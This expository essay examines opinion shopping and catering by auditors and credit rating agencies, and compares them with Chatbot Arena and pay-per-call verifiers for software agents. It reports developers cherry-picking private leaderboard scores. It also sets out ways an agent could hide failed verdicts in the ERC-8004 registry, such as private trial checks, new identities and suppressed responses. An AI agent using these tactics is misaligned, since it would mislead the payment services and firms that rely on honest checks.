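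Audit committees on US boards, which are supposed to oversee the hiring and firing of auditors, could see more than investors could. Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of a dismissal when shopping seemed to be the motive. Independent members were more likely to leave a committee after it disapproved of such a dismissal. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have removed them.

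Later work supports the basic finding, within limits. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) applied Lennox's method to a long series of Spanish data. They found successful shopping by companies that changed audit firm, but not by companies that changed the partner in charge within a firm. An earlier study of China had found successful shopping at the partner level too. The opportunity to shop seems to depend on the market and on how much the available checkers differ.

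All of this evidence relies on predicted opinions, since nobody can observe what the rejected auditor would have written. It also cannot easily separate a lenient new auditor from one that softens its opinion to win the client, which is called catering and takes different tests to detect.

Lennox's companies also differ from the purchasing agent in that they foresaw a bad opinion and left their auditor before it was written, instead of collecting five opinions and hiding four. A software agent that has learned from past jobs which scanner tends to pass its code can do the same with a single request. A complete record of requests would then show one request and one pass, with no hidden result for unravelling to expose.

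### Securities with a single rating

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for shopping in structured finance, where banks pool mortgages and other loans and sell claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Some tranches are paid before others and are therefore safer. The issuer could have a tranche rated by Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Fitch or some combination of them. An issuer that had shopped successfully might show only the rating it liked, so Benmelech and Dlugosz checked whether tranches with a single rating later did worse.

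Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches. After they allowed for the type of security and the year of issue, tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Among tranches that started with AAA, the highest rating, the gap was 13.8 points in one version of the analysis, while in another it was 7.7 points and statistically unclear. The raw figures point away from shopping. By January 2008 the agencies had downgraded 12.8 percent of tranches with one rating, 16.2 percent of those with two and 21.8 percent of those with three. But issuers may have needed more ratings for complicated securities, which were also more likely to go wrong.

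About 70 percent of the single ratings came from S&P, and tranches with only an S&P rating were the most likely to be downgraded. One reason may be that S&P's model for securities backed by corporate debt assumed no correlation between the fortunes of companies in different industries, which made the securities look safer. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and 14 of those deals had no rating from anyone else. An analyst at the bank Nomura thought this was probably a sign of shopping.

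Issuers who know that one agency's model is lenient can go straight to that agency, much as Lennox's companies left an auditor before receiving a bad opinion. Software checkers may be even easier to predict, because an agent that can run a published scanner on its own machine can learn what the scanner will pass before making any official request.

Shopping of this kind can explain only part of the ratings collapse, because 86 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz attribute much of the collapse to statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a bad economy. If every agency makes that mistake, an issuer gets an inflated rating wherever it goes. They also note that an issuer can threaten to drop one of two agencies, which might make both lenient. The security would still carry two ratings, so this test would not detect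 the shopping.

Their figures are also some evidence against Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81 percent of the tranches that both rated, which leaves issuers little disagreement to exploit. But the data include only ratings that issuers chose to show, not those they requested and then discarded, where the largest disagreements would be.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

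AI developers have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only the one they released. From January to March 2025, the study counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard, just before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. The paper's conference version reports that the developer with 27 versions made one public, and it took second place.

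Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, without telling the organizers. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

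Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, objected in a reply to the paper that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but anyone who picks the best of several scores benefits from this kind of error. The margins were about ±20 points. If they are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, so the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

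More votes reduce the error. In Arena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical copies gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from their simulation, about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 from 10 in another. Arena replied that these figures depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. Arena's lower figure seems the better guide to the effect of luck alone.

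Real versions of a model differ from one another, however. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes a lucky score from a better version, and treats finding the better version as part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the score is used to measure how much Arena's visitors like the released model. The score is a less reliable measure of general quality, because the developer may have picked the version that best suits those visitors' tastes. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public response did not address the cherry-picking, which rewards developers for gaming the leaderboard and leaves the public with no record of their weaker attempts.

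Arena has dealt with part of the problem. It used to count votes from before a model's release towards the total the model needed for a place on the leaderboard. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a score that relies on those votes as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new ones. The new votes reduce the effect of luck because they played no part in choosing the winner. In the earlier example, work whose best score out of three averaged 74.2 would average 70 on a new check.

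The policy still lets a developer test several private versions and withdraw any of them during testing, and Arena reports the results only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Neither change appears in the entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from late April to late October 2026. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, however, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

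This market is the closest of the three to a software agent's position. Companies can't change auditors very often and credit ratings are expensive, but another private test costs a developer little once it has the versions to test. Another $2 verdict costs a purchasing agent even less, so an agent could plausibly shop far more than companies do. None of these studies observed an agent shopping for itself.

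### A public record of requests

ERC-8004, the registry standard for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, would come closer to a full record of requests. Besides identity and reputation registries, it provides for a Validation Registry, through which agents can ask for checks of their work. Under the specification published by Ethereum, a check runs as follows:

1. The agent's owner or operator files a request that names a validator and points to the material it needs.
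2. The registry announces the request in a public event that shows the agent and the validator. Nobody can delete it.
3. The named validator, and no one else, can post a response from 0 for a fail to 100 for a pass.
4. Anyone can list all of the agent's requests and look up the responses. They can also ask for the number and average of the responses, and can restrict this summary to particular validators.

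The agent's side can therefore still choose the checker, but it cannot request a check in secret. It is not yet clear whether this discourages shopping. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, followed ERC-8004 on three blockchains from its launch on January 29 to May 13, 2026, and found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry, although the identity and reputation registries were both running. In June, the official code repository added those same two registries on another network, according to 0G Labs (2026).

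Suppose the purchasing agent sends requests to five validators through such a registry, and four respond with 0 and one with 100. The agent then refers the payment service to the validator that responded with 100. If the service requests a summary for that validator alone, it gets one response with an average of 100. If it didn't filter by validator, it would get five responses with an average of 20.

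The payment service does need a filter, because an agent's owner could set up 20 validators of its own and have each award 100, which would lift the unfiltered average to 84. (Fake reviews are a similar problem for the reputation registry.) But the service should filter by its own list of trusted validators, not the agent's suggestion. It should also check the full list of requests, where the four fails would still be visible.

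Even a careful reader could miss some shopping:

- The agent can buy a trial verdict privately, and file a public request only after a pass.
- The owner can move to a new identity and leave the failed requests with the old one. Identities are easy to create in bulk: Xiong and colleagues found that 48 percent of registered agents on Ethereum came from batch transactions, the largest of which created 182 at once.
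- A validator can leave a request unanswered. The specification does not oblige it to respond, so a suppressed fail looks the same as an outage.
- A validator can answer the same request more than once. This allows for provisional and final verdicts, but a simple lookup returns only the latest one. A reader would have to search the event log to find an earlier fail.

The registry would make it easy to detect the crudest kind of shopping, in which an agent openly asks five validators for a check and advertises the only pass. It would help much less against an agent that already knows which validator is lenient, unless the relying party or a separate validator network decides which validators are accepted.

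## How fees bend a checker's verdict

A checker is *catering* when it shades its verdict to win or keep the business of the party it checks. It would judge the same work differently if someone else were paying. With shopping, each checker would give the same verdict whoever paid, and the bias comes from which verdicts reach the relying party. A complete record of requests would therefore expose the verdicts that an agent had withheld, but not those that a checker had softened to please a customer.

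Requiring the purchasing agent to disclose every verdict can even make a bogus supplier look safer. If five verifiers have all grown lenient to keep the agent's business, the payment service will see five passes instead of one.

Most checks leave some room for judgement, so a checker can cater to a customer by settling doubtful points in the customer's favour, without taking a bribe or even making a conscious decision. Catering is hard to prove because it requires working out what the checker would have told someone who wasn't a customer. It is easier to prove in credit ratings than in most markets, because several agencies often rate the same bond, the agencies changed whom they charged, and defaults eventually show which ratings were too high.

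### How issuers came to pay for ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA down to C or D, and ratings of BBB and above count as investment grade. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) explains that a higher rating lowers the issuer's borrowing costs because rules for banks, insurers and pension funds depend on ratings, and many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds. The issuer pays for the rating and wants it to be high, while investors read it for free and want it to be accurate.

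The rating agencies first sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for subscribers to share ratings with people who had not paid. Regulators probably also contributed to the change. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) describes how US regulators came to use ratings to decide which investments were eligible, which gave issuers a stronger reason to obtain one.

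Bond issuers pay the rating agency a fee when they sell a bond and an annual fee while it is outstanding. Before 2008, an agency typically received its fee only if the issuer used the rating, as Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) note in *The Credit Ratings Game*. Regular customers could also renegotiate the list price.

The pressure on rating agencies to please clients was probably greatest in structured finance, where a few banks brought them most of their business. In one sample of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt cut into tranches, 11 arrangers accounted for 92 percent of the deals based on subprime mortgages. An agency that upset one of them could lose the fees from many future deals. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, and from 2007 the agencies downgraded these securities in large numbers. The downgrades alone don't prove that the agencies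 catered to the banks, since honest agencies with bad models would have had to make them too.

### When inflating a rating pays

Bolton and colleagues built a model to work out when an agency would knowingly give too high a rating. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with some known probability. With a single agency, events run as follows:

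1. The agency posts its fee.
2. It examines the investment, receives a signal that is usually but not always right, and proposes a rating of "good" or "bad".
3. The issuer sees the proposed rating, decides whether to buy and publish it, and sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the price and any published rating, and decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays out or defaults.

The issuer never buys a bad rating, because it would only lower the price. An agency that receives a bad signal and reports it therefore earns nothing on this deal. If it proposes a good rating instead, it earns the fee, but a default will reveal that it misled investors, who will then ignore its ratings. The agency inflates the rating when:

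fee > *e* × *p* × ρ

Here *e* is the chance that the signal is right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of the future profits the agency would lose.

The fee the issuer will pay depends on the investors. *Trusting* investors take ratings at face value. They may be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out, or whose rules require only a good rating. *Sophisticated* investors understand the agency's incentives and disregard a rating the agency would have given to any investment.

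For example, suppose an agency's signal is right 90 percent of the time, bad investments default half the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $1 million. An inflated rating then has a 45 percent chance of ending in exposure, so it costs the agency an expected $450,000. Suppose also that the issuer would earn $1 million without a rating, and $2.2 million with a good rating if every investor were trusting. Only trusting investors buy on an inflated rating. If they make up 80 percent of the market, the issuer earns $1.76 million and will pay up to $760,000 for the rating, so the agency inflates. If they make up 60 percent, the issuer earns $1.32 million and will pay at most $320,000, so the agency does better to be honest.

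An honest agency in this example can charge at most $450,000. At any higher fee it would gain by inflating its ratings, and sophisticated investors, who can work that out, would stop believing the agency even if it had never inflated one.

The agency can start inflating ratings even if its character hasn't changed. In a boom, bad investments may default only 20 percent of the time, which cuts the expected cost of inflating to $180,000. If the other figures stay the same, the agency now inflates even when 60 percent of investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in booms, both for this reason and because more investors are trusting then.

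They also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings large or repeated deals. Mählmann (2011) found some evidence of this among ordinary companies in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* Firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, as they paid less for those firms' bonds. Mählmann's explanation includes both pressure on the agency and the possibility that long-standing clients have learned which information impresses it.

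### Why a second agency may not help

Policymakers have often hoped that competition would keep rating agencies honest. Bolton and colleagues add a second agency to the model and let the issuer publish either rating, both or neither. A second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, so neither agency can charge as much, and each is less tempted to inflate its ratings. But each agency probably also has less future business to lose if it is caught inflating, which gives it less reason to be honest.

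Even if both agencies stay honest, the issuer gains from having two. As with the purchasing agent's verifiers, a second opinion gives a bad investment another chance to be approved by mistake. The issuer publishes the approval and sells to the trusting investors at a high price. In the model, the total gains to everyone are lower with two honest agencies than with one honest agency, but higher than with a single agency that inflates its ratings.

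*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) models the trade-off between fees and reputation and reaches an even less favourable result, with competing agencies inflating ratings more than a monopolist would. Both results depend on how the models assume inflated ratings are exposed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, investors catch an inflated rating only when the investment defaults. In practice, a rival's lower rating might warn them much earlier, if the rival has a reason to publish it.

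Another remedy follows from the model. If the issuer pays in advance and owes the same fee whatever the rating, the agency gains nothing on that deal by inflating the rating. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, obtained terms of this kind from the three big agencies in 2008. Those terms left issuers free to hide a bad rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require disclosure of every rating an issuer had paid for. But an agency that has already been paid gains nothing from careful work. In the model, it spends so little on the examination that its rating is no better than a coin toss, so someone has to oversee its methods.

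### When S&P began to charge issuers

For about four years, until July 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, then rose to match them. Because Moody's charged issuers throughout and rated the same bonds, a general change in bond quality cannot explain why S&P's ratings caught up.

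S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P would gain most from catering to issuers.

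The strongest case against this reading comes from the same episode. Bonsall (2014) argues in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* that an issuer will share private information with an agency it has a contract with, which should improve the ratings. He found that when agencies paid by issuers gave more optimistic ratings, the rated companies went on to earn higher profits. These agencies also became more accurate and timely in predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors.

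S&P's ratings rose, but it is disputed whether the bonds deserved the higher ratings. The increases were concentrated among weaker issuers, which does not settle the question because private information may be most valuable for rating those companies. The link with higher fees fits catering to issuers better, although an agency may also work harder on a rating that earns a higher fee. Better information could have made the ratings more accurate overall even if some large or weak issuers got higher ratings than they deserved.

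Bonsall and other researchers later studied 537 companies from 2003 to 2015 and found that ratings were more accurate for riskier companies, as Weidner (2022) reports in *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters*. They suggest that agencies take the most care where a mistake would embarrass them most. But all of those companies paid for their ratings, so we can learn little from the comparison about what would happen if someone else paid.

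### The growth of Fitch

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when Fitch entered as a third large agency in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In real estate, its average share rose from 17 percent in the late 1990s to 42 percent in the early 2000s, but in air, water, truck and pipeline transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. Because Fitch's growth varied by industry, Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P changed more where Fitch gained more share.

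Their ratings in those industries moved closer to AAA and became less informative. In the same analysis, when Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch had a large share.

Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated over 99.95 percent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Issuers were therefore not dropping the stricter agencies and showing investors only the remaining ratings. A more serious objection is that Fitch may have grown fastest where companies had become harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default no less well where Fitch was strong, so the companies had probably not become harder to judge. They also got similar results using only the growth predicted by Fitch's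 1995 market shares. These checks weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because Fitch still chose where to compete.

It is less clear why the older agencies would rate issuers more favorably when issuers kept using them anyway. One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that Fitch's arrival reduced the future profits of Moody's and S&P, which left them with less reason to protect their reputations. This corresponds to a lower ρ in Bolton and colleagues' rule.

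### Testing catering against shopping

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested the two explanations against each other on 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. If issuers shopped among honest agencies, a CDO with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than one that could obtain only a single AAA. If the agencies catered to issuers, the second AAA would not have indicated higher quality.

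CDOs that only one of the two agencies had rated turned out to be safer than those that both had rated. Their odds of an "event of default", a formal notice that a deal has breached its terms, were roughly a third as high. Yet investors had demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on them, as if shopping were the problem.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with a single rating did worse. Griffin and colleagues point out that the earlier study looked at the securities inside CDOs instead of the CDOs themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Their own comparison also has a weakness. Only 11 percent of the deals had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and those deals may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

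A second test avoids the problem by looking only at CDOs that both agencies rated. Griffin and colleagues obtained each agency's modeling assumptions for 716 of these. The agencies' estimates for the same deal often differed, by an average of 30 percent for default probability and by 57 percent for how strongly defaults would be correlated. Even so, they almost always gave AAA to the same tranches.

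The agencies reconciled their ratings by departing from their models. When the AAA share of a deal was ten percent larger under Moody's model than under S&P's, S&P approved a share seven percent larger than its own model's result. When S&P's model gave the larger share by the same margin, Moody's exceeded its own model's result by 3.5 percent. The agencies did not discuss ratings with each other, but a banker who dealt with both could tell one what the other would accept. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the US inquiry into the financial crisis that he had felt able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker on that deal brought in another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

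The agencies later downgraded the deals with the largest upward adjustments more than the rest. That counts against the innocent explanation that analysts knew something their models left out, because those deals should then have done at least as well as the others. When S&P had originally judged a deal's assets to be riskier than Moody's had, it also downgraded that deal more severely than Moody's did, as if each agency had gone back to its first opinion.

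This is the most direct evidence of catering in the rating studies, because it compares what an agency published with the output of its own model. It doesn't show a motive in any single deal, and Griffin and colleagues describe their regressions as approximations. They also warn against separating catering from shopping too sharply, since an agency has a reason to cater only if the issuer could shop elsewhere.

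Rules introduced after the crisis may have reduced catering, but recent evidence is indirect. Since 2013 the European Union has required at least two ratings for a structured product, and agencies must submit their ratings to a public platform. Karimov and colleagues examined 12,469 European tranches issued from 1998 to 2018. They treated identical ratings from every agency as a possible sign of catering, though agencies that rate honestly will often agree too. After the reforms, investors no longer demanded extra interest when the agencies agreed, but signs of shopping persisted. The extra interest may have disappeared because investors came to trust the agencies more, with or without good reason. Karimov and colleagues also leave open how much of the change came from the new rules and how much from the crisis itself.

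### Ratings that investors pay for

If issuers' fees bend ratings, investors could pay the agencies instead. Some agencies still work this way, and the best known is Egan-Jones in the United States. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality ...?*, studied what S&P did when Egan-Jones began to rate the same companies. He compared S&P's ratings of 588 firms between 1999 and 2011 with an estimate of each firm's chance of default, before and after Egan-Jones began rating it.

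S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to credit risk, according to a 2014 digest of the study by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Egan-Jones may have started covering companies just as their risks became more visible, which would improve any agency's ratings but would not easily explain why S&P ignored higher ratings from Egan-Jones.

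The quality of the older agencies' ratings fell as Fitch grew and rose when Egan-Jones arrived. Who pays a new competitor therefore matters more than how many competitors there are. Issuers could take their business to Fitch, whereas Egan-Jones had no issuer to please and could embarrass S&P by publishing a lower rating. Evidence from China supports this. *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements from issuer- versus investor-paid rating agencies* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that the arrival of China Bond Rating, a partly investor-paid agency that started in 2010, reduced ratings inflation at nine issuer-paid agencies.

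Ratings paid for by investors are not necessarily better than those paid for by issuers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with each of the three large agencies, which are paid by issuers. They found that neither way of paying produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, but it also reversed itself more often.

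These results are evidence against the claim that being paid by the issuer always ruins a rating. They are weaker evidence that payment has no effect, because the agencies differ in many other ways, including their access to companies' private information. And if Egan-Jones has made S&P more careful, as Xia found, comparing the two will understate how lax S&P would be without Egan-Jones.

Investors can also want an inaccurate rating. A fund that wants a high return but may hold only investment-grade bonds benefits from a generous rating on a risky bond. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) also concludes that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they buy, though scrutiny from the rated company's own investors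 can counteract this.

The greater obstacle is that investors can use a rating without paying for it. Suppose a thorough rating costs $200,000 and would save each of 50 investors $10,000. It is worth $500,000 to them together, but none would buy it alone. If 25 shared the cost, each would pay $8,000 and come out $2,000 ahead. Anyone who let the others pay and then copied their trades would gain the full $10,000. If enough investors wait for others to pay, nobody produces the rating.

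Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, includes this free-riding in a model where both kinds of agency compete. In the model, investor-paid ratings are more accurate but never take over the market. They also leave society worse off, because two agencies do the same research. This conclusion is in some tension with Xia's finding, since a duplicate rating may be worth its cost if it makes the first agency more honest.

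### Verifiers that an agent pays by the call

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a software verifier's verdicts change with its fees or its prospect of repeat business. The rating evidence can still help show where the pressure would come from.

Paying in advance removes one source of bias. Under x402, the agent authorizes payment before it receives the verdict, so the verifier earns the same two cents for a fail as for a pass. This resembles the advance fee in Bolton and colleagues' remedy. But a verifier that returns a fail can still lose the agent's next call and the thousands after it. A bond issuer unhappy with its rating agency may have to wait until its next bond to change agencies, while a software agent can switch verifiers within a second.

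An agent rewards leniency if it stays with a verifier after a pass and switches after a fail. Suppose two verifiers each charge two cents per call. The strict one fails 20 percent of the agent's jobs, and the lenient one fails 5 percent. In the long run, the lenient verifier gets 80 percent of the calls. Over a million calls, it earns $16,000 and the strict one earns $4,000.

So far neither verifier has catered. The agent's rule has moved business towards the lenient one, much as shopping does. But if the strict verifier's owner loosens it until it also fails 5 percent of jobs, its share rises to half and its income to $10,000. This can happen without the owner intending to please anyone, because a company that tries several settings and keeps the one that retains the most customers will end up with the same setting. The company can also learn what its rivals pass by buying a few of their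 verdicts, whereas S&P and Moody's had to rely on hints from bankers.

A verifier with thousands of small customers may be safe from this pressure if they choose independently, since no single one could hurt it much. But if many firms use the same purchasing agent with the same rule for picking verifiers, they will all leave together, and the verifier is in the same position as an agency facing 11 large banks.

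The model's restraint on inflation may also be weaker for software. An agency loses business when investors connect a default with its rating. A firm that receives useless parts may not know which verifier approved the supplier, and the agent that chose the verifier may have finished its task weeks before. If nobody connects the false pass with the verifier, the verifier loses no business, however much it has at stake. A payment service that accepts any valid pass is equivalent to a market made up entirely of trusting investors.

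Mistakes should be easier to catch in some software checks than in credit ratings, because a bond may take years to default, while a test can reveal broken code the same day. A firm that compared each verifier's verdicts with its own record of failures could soon see which verifiers were too lenient. The threat of losing the firm's business would then discourage false passes.

The firm or the payment service could also pay for the verdict. Free-riding should be less of a problem than with bonds when the verdict concerns a single order, because hardly anyone else has a use for it. A check of a software package that thousands of firms install is more like a bond rating, since each firm would gain by waiting for another to pay. The new payer may also have a reason to prefer a verifier that approves orders, as a payment service does if it earns a commission on every completed order.

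## Whether reputation keeps a hired checker honest

A checker that changes its verdict to please one customer risks losing the others, and one long-standing view is that this risk is enough to keep checkers honest. The economist Jonathan Karpoff made this case during the Enron scandal, in comments published by the University of Washington. He argued that millions of business deals take place every day without government oversight, and that market discipline is largely what keeps people honest. He expected some accounting firms to build stronger reputations for honesty and charge more as a result.

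The rating models make a simple version of this argument when they weigh a fee against the chance of exposure. In full, it needs four things to be true:

1. False verdicts come to light.
2. People trace them to the checker that gave them.
3. The checker then loses more in future business than the false verdict earned.
4. The checker cannot start again under a new name.

A weakness in one condition reduces the value of the others. Suppose a false pass has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, a discovered false pass has a 50 percent chance of being traced to the checker, and a checker identified this way has an 80 percent chance of being unable to escape its reputation by changing its name. The checker then has a 20 percent chance of suffering for the false pass. If it would lose $50,000 in future profits, its expected cost is $10,000, and a customer whose business is worth more than that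 to the checker can buy a false pass.

### Why a large auditor has more to lose

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the best-known version of the argument. An auditor that already knows a client's books can audit them more cheaply than a newcomer, and switching also takes the client time and money. The existing auditor can therefore keep charging a little more than its costs for years. Those future profits give the client some power over the auditor, but the profits from its other clients act as collateral, because the auditor could lose them if it were caught misreporting for this one.

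Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profits, and an auditor can keep one of them only by approving false accounts. The chance of exposure is 10 percent, and exposure would drive away half of the other clients. An auditor with three clients faces an expected loss of $100,000 if it approves the accounts and a loss of $1 million if it refuses, so it approves them. With 100 clients, the expected loss from approving rises to $4.95 million, so the auditor refuses.

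The usual reply is that the future profits that serve as collateral also make the auditor dependent on its clients. Clients differ in size, and if one of the 100 clients is worth $10 million, the large auditor gives in to that client too.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that a large firm may not need any single account to survive, but a partner's career can depend heavily on one. Such a partner is in much the same position as a small auditor. Their review found that studies of whether larger firms resist pressure better were inconclusive.

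A firm can try to correct for this by giving somebody else the power to overrule the partner. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a Professional Standards Group for this purpose, but the highest levels of the firm overruled its recommendations about the Enron account. Partners protecting their own accounts therefore don't fully explain the failure, since the people who overruled the group had the whole firm's reputation to consider.

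### How false accounts come to light

Large accounting frauds do come to light, but often years later. Waste Management, another Andersen client, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Kanebo, a Japanese cosmetics company, overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) for the fiscal years 1999 to 2003 and revealed the fraud in 2004. But a company that hides one bad year and then recovers may never be caught, so nobody can say what share of false audit opinions is discovered.

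Auditors sign their opinions, so it is easy to find out who audited a company. Deciding how much blame the auditor deserves is harder, since an honest auditor can also miss a well-hidden fraud. Stanford GSB (2007) describes a model in which investors are unsure of an auditor's integrity and revise their view with every report it issues. In this model, one poor audit lowers the share prices of the auditor's other clients. This doesn't require proof of dishonesty, but investors must learn that the audit was poor.

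Proof that a checker was dishonest is rare. In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on whether consulting work compromised audits, and the industry replied that there was no evidence it had tainted a single one. Moore and colleagues compare this to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. Consulting work may compromise audits in general even if nobody can prove that it compromised a particular audit.

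### What exposure cost Andersen and ChuoAoyama

Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its part in the Enron scandal, which seems to support the reputation argument. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after it admitted shredding documents, and suggests that investors had lost confidence in its audits.

Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, attribute the fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients to a sharp drop in oil prices at the same time, combined with a mix of industries that differed from that of the other large firms' clients. This could also explain why clients of Andersen's Houston office did worse than the rest. Two other Enron-related events also gave little support to a reputation effect.

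It is also hard to tell why Andersen's clients left. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) reviews research finding that 95 percent of the switches came after prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. By then, clients had good reason to leave a firm that might soon close, whatever they thought of its audits. Some clients, though, had begun leaving in 2000 and early 2001, after the Waste Management affair and other failures but before Enron's problems came to light.

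Skinner and Srinivasan looked for a cleaner test of reputation in Japan, where investors hardly ever sued auditors. Kanebo's auditor was ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers and one of the country's largest audit firms. In 2005, prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices and indicted three of its auditors, who later pleaded guilty. Yet the firm went only from 471 listed clients to 469 that fiscal year.

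In May 2006, Japan's financial regulator suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama for two months, and PwC split the business into two firms, Misuzu and the smaller Aarata. About a quarter of the clients left for unrelated auditors. Larger companies and those with more room to grow, which needed investors' trust more, were more likely to leave. None of the clients that left around the suspension had the same partners signing their accounts at the new firm, so they were not simply following their auditors.

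This is good evidence that reputation matters even without lawsuits, but it took a lot to drive clients away. ChuoAoyama had already been implicated in three other accounting frauds, and clients began leaving in large numbers only after an official penalty. The suspension also made leaving easier, because clients were supposed to find a temporary auditor anyway. Most clients stayed with one of the two successor firms.

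Evidence from other countries is mixed. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, studied KPMG in Germany, where the law limits auditors' liability. More clients than usual left KPMG after a fraud at ComROAD, which it audited. Most were small and had recently gone public, so KPMG may have dropped them because they were risky, as Skinner and Srinivasan note. In the UK, Lennox found that clients generally did not leave their auditors after audit failures between 1987 and 1994.

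In the Japanese case, ChuoAoyama largely continued under a new name, Misuzu, but this did not fool clients. Murase, Numata and Takeda found in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that clients more concerned about their own reputation tended to leave Misuzu. After accounting irregularities emerged at another client, PwC announced in February 2007 that Misuzu would close.

The people who worked at the firm had an easier time. When its remaining clients moved to other audit firms, many of the same partners kept signing their accounts. Individuals can therefore continue working under another firm's name, even though a firm may find it hard to shed its own.

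### Lawsuits as a second restraint

An auditor that approves false accounts may also have to compensate investors. Like a loss of reputation, liability depends on someone discovering the false verdict and connecting it with the auditor. But liability does not depend on future business, so it can restrain an auditor that is about to retire or doesn't expect the client to return. Investors can recover no more than the auditor's assets and insurance will cover.

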